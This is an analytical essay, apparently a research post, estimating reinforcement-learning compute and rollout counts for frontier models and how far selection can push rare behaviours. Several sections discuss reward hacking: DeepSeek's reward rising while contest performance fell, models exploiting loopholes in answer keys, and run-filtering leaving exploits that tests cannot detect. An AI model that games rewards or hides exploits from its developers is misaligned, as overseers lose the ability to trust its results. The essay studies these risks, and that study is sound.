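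In a model with $P$ active parameters, generating a rollout of $L$ tokens takes about $2PL$ arithmetic operations. Updating the weights on it takes another $6PL$, for a forward and a backward pass. A developer who spends $C$ operations on reinforcement learning can then afford about

$$N\approx\frac{C}{8PL}$$

rollouts.

We can check the formula against R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained on 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At the H800's peak speed of $9.89\times10^{14}$ operations per second, that would be $3.6\times10^{23}$ operations. Reinforcement learning reaches only a small fraction of peak speed because processors generate text much less efficiently than they train on it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5% to 20% of peak in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix. With the appendix's range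 and an average rollout of 10,000 tokens, the formula predicts between 1.2 and 12 million rollouts. The true number was 5.3 million, which corresponds to 4.4% of peak speed.

The check is weak because the assumed range spans a factor of ten and the average rollout length is also a guess. The reasoning examples DeepSeek later collected for fine-tuning averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in code. If R1-Zero's rollouts had averaged 7,000 tokens, the processors would have run at about 3% of peak.

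The formula also omits some computation. In a standard model, the work per token rises with the length of the preceding text, so a budget allows fewer million-token rollouts than the formula implies. On the other hand, many programs skip the update for rollouts that provide no signal. *AgenticRoboRL* trains on at most 16 responses from each episode, however long it is.

There seems to be no public estimate of how much computation went into reinforcement learning for any closed model of 2026. Khatri and colleagues cite increases of more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and of a similar size from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4, but these ratios don't give absolute amounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). Those totals only put an upper limit on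 the computing power used for reinforcement learning.

In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) put the computing power devoted to reinforcement learning that year in the tens of thousands of processors. Thirty thousand H800s running for 90 days at 5% of peak would perform about $10^{25}$ operations. Ten times as many, $10^{26}$, would cost about 1.1 billion dollars on the same processors at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about 500 million dollars in 2024 on all the final training runs behind its released models, including pretraining. The figure of $10^{26}$ operations is an assumption, but it seems possible for the largest developers in 2026, given newer chips and much larger budgets.

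If the model has 100 billion active parameters, the formula gives the following numbers of rollouts.

| Operations spent on reinforcement learning | Rollouts of 10,000 tokens | Rollouts of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 1.3 billion | 13 million |
| $10^{26}$ | 13 billion | 130 million |
| $10^{27}$ | 130 billion | 1.3 billion |

The number of active parameters is also uncertain. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Two smaller models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues' *INTELLECT-3*, each have about 12 billion. With 35 billion active parameters, $10^{26}$ operations would be enough for about 36 billion rollouts of 10,000 tokens.

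### What the counts would mean for independent draws

If scores were normal and every rollout were an independent draw from the base model, none of this uncertainty would matter much.

| Draws | Where the number comes from | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | R1-Zero's attempts at an average question | 2.0 |
| 25,600 | TTT-Discover's attempts at one problem | 4.1 |
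| 5.3 million | R1-Zero's whole run | 5.2 |
| 100 million | About $10^{26}$ operations, million-token rollouts | 5.7 |
| 10 billion | About $10^{26}$ operations, 10,000-token rollouts | 6.4 |
| 10 trillion | A thousand times as many | 7.4 |

A run about 1,900 times as large as R1-Zero reaches little more than one standard deviation further, and another factor of a thousand adds one more. A tenfold error in the compute estimate changes the estimated reach by about a third of a standard deviation. Under this model, even someone who didn't know a frontier developer's budget could say that its search reaches six or seven standard deviations and no further.

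DeepSeek's experience suggests that such a figure does not guarantee safety. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards because it had found that models exploit neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. It trained the final R1 model against reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 updates. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more updates of this kind can lead to reward hacking, and gives an example where the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. At 512 rollouts per update, 400 updates are about 200,000 rollouts, which as independent draws would reach 4.5 standard deviations. Developers therefore encountered reward hacking with far fewer rollouts than the largest budgets allow.

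### Rounds and remaining variation

R1-Zero's training made 10,400 updates, but the policy used for sampling changed only once every 16 updates. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time with fixed weights, split them into 16 batches and made one update on each, so the whole run had 650 rounds. Within each round, the rollouts for any one question were independent draws from a single policy.

Suppose each round of a 650-round run raises the average score by only a hundredth of a base standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged. By the end, the average rollout scores 6.5 standard deviations above the base mean. A base draw scores that high about once in 25 billion attempts, so the typical output scores higher than the best of 10 billion independent base draws.

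Now suppose that the spread shrinks by 1% in each round and that each step shrinks with it. The steps then add up to

$$0.01\times(1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots)\approx 1$$

standard deviation. About one base draw in six scores that high. Both runs score 5.3 million rollouts in 650 rounds, yet the equivalent number of draws is 25 billion for the first and about 6 for the second.

These figures depend on an idealized score, and real rewards are often pass or fail. Measured results nevertheless show that extra rollouts can't replace further rounds or a better training method. Cheng and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem within a fixed total budget of rollouts. The best number rose with the budget and then levelled off. On easy problems, with 32 problems per batch, 512 attempts per problem did best at large budgets, and going up to 2,048 did not improve results further. They conclude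 that parallel attempts and sequential updates are not interchangeable.

Changing the policy more often doesn't necessarily raise the final score. Khatri and colleagues compared generating rollouts in large blocks with a method that sends new weights to the generating processors after every update, even in the middle of a rollout. The second method learned faster, but both approached about the same final pass rate.

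Their fitted curve has an explicit ceiling. If $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ the ceiling, the pass rate after $C$ units of computation is

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computation at which half the possible gain has arrived and $B$ sets the steepness. With $B=1$, a run ten times as long as $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ gets 91% of the gain, and one a hundred times as long gets 99%. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fit is right, no number of extra rollouts would have taken the less precise version to 0.61. A ceiling on an average pass rate isn't a ceiling on every kind of score, however, and a reward model's rating may have no such limit.

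*How to scale RL*, an Interconnects newsletter article about the study, says a model often makes about 80% of its accuracy gain in the first few steps. Microsoft AI reports that its model kept improving over many thousands of steps, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. Even so, each equal improvement took several times as much training as the one before.

The length of a rollout limits how many rounds a training run can have. At 100 tokens per second, a million-token rollout takes about 2.8 hours, so a 100-day training run has time for at most about 860 of them in sequence. Buying more processors increases the number of rollouts in each round but not the number of rounds. Asynchronous training, which *Nemotron 3 Super* uses on a large scale, lets updates continue while long rollouts finish, but a rollout's score still can't affect training until the rollout ends.

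### Many tasks instead of one pool

R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts were spread over about 208,000 questions, an average of about 26 attempts per question. Training went through the questions 1.6 times and made 16 attempts each time a question came up, so most questions got 32 attempts and the rest got 16. TTT-Discover made a thousand times as many attempts at its one problem, with about 1/200 as many rollouts in total.

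Whether the relevant number of rollouts is 26 or 5.3 million depends on how many questions a loophole works on. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million base probability of exploiting a loophole on any question where it exists. If the loophole works on every question, R1-Zero's rollouts would include about five examples of it, even if training never changed that probability. If it works on one question in a thousand, about 5,300 rollouts could exploit it, and the chance that at least one does is about half a percent. If it depends on a mistake in the answer key for one question, the chance is about 0.003%.

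The same holds for correct solutions. An insight that solves only one question has 26 chances to appear, while a habit that helps with many questions, such as checking arithmetic, can earn rewards throughout the run. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the frequency of words like "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's output rose five- to sevenfold during training.

Frontier training covers more kinds of task than R1-Zero's training did. Barber and Denain describe reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings where models attempt tasks and receive scores, as central to how the leading companies train. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments within a year. If a developer spread 10 billion rollouts evenly over a million tasks, each task would receive 10,000. If scores were independent draws from a normal distribution,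 the highest score on each task would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 6.4 if all 10 billion rollouts went to one task.

Pooling the scores wouldn't make sense, because a pass on an easy question and a pass on a hard one both earn one point but are not equally rare under the base model. The equivalent number of draws is meaningful only for a particular task, or for a behaviour that occurs across tasks and has a measurable base rate.

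### Selection between runs and between generations

The final training run is only part of what a developer tries. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If OpenAI had spent all of the rest on abandoned reinforcement-learning runs, it would have scored roughly ten times as many rollouts as it did in its final runs. Under the independent model, that would add another third of a standard deviation.

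But choosing between runs is a different kind of selection, because it acts on whole policies and training methods. Khatri and colleagues first tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the winners, checked the combination in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and then trained one model for 100,000. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, enough for at most about 25 runs of 16,000. Despite the small number of runs, this process works like the re-centring search, since each stage starts from the previous stage's winners.

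Microsoft AI organizes its pretraining research in the same way. It tests each proposed change on a series of increasingly large models, adds the changes it accepts to the baseline, and starts again from there. It calls the overall process a "hill-climbing machine".

Developers also choose among checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in a run. *AgenticRoboRL* ran nine rounds and reported the model from the sixth, which had done best on validation tasks. If nine checkpoints were equally good and their measured scores differed only by independent noise, the highest score would be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of that noise, on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh cases removes this bias, and *AgenticRoboRL* kept its training, validation and final test cases separate.

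Rejecting runs also changes which exploits reach the released model. Suppose 50% of runs learn an exploit that is easy to notice, 10% learn one that nobody notices, and the rest learn none. If the developer discards every run with a visible exploit, the share of remaining runs with a hidden one rises from 10% to 20%. The released model is still safer overall, because the share of runs with any exploit falls from 60% to 20%, but the developer's tests can't detect the exploits that remain.

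One model's selected answers can also become training data for the next. To make the final R1, DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and kept only the correct ones. It retrained the original base model on about 600,000 of these reasoning examples and 200,000 others, then applied reinforcement learning again. The retrained model's typical answers therefore resembled the earlier model's correct ones even before this second round of reinforcement learning.

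DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the same 800,000 examples, and ProRL and then BroRL built on one of them. The count of 20 million rollouts for BroRL therefore leaves out the thousands of earlier ProRL updates and all the selection that went into R1's answers. Microsoft AI, by contrast, excluded AI-generated text from pretraining as far as it could and started reinforcement learning without any examples of reasoning from other models, so MAI-Thinking-1 inherited much less.

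Rarity multiplies across generations, while the number of rollouts adds. Suppose each of four generations makes typical a behaviour that the previous model produced once in a thousand attempts. The last generation then typically does something the original model would have done once in a trillion attempts. It takes about a thousand rollouts per generation for the new behaviour to first appear, or about four thousand in total, plus those needed to make each behaviour common.

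This requires every generation to select for the same thing and keep earlier gains. Developers often interrupt the process on purpose. According to Patel and AJ, Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying its reward signals and monitoring training. Once developers close a loophole, the next generation gets no reward for exploiting it, but developers can only close loopholes they have found.
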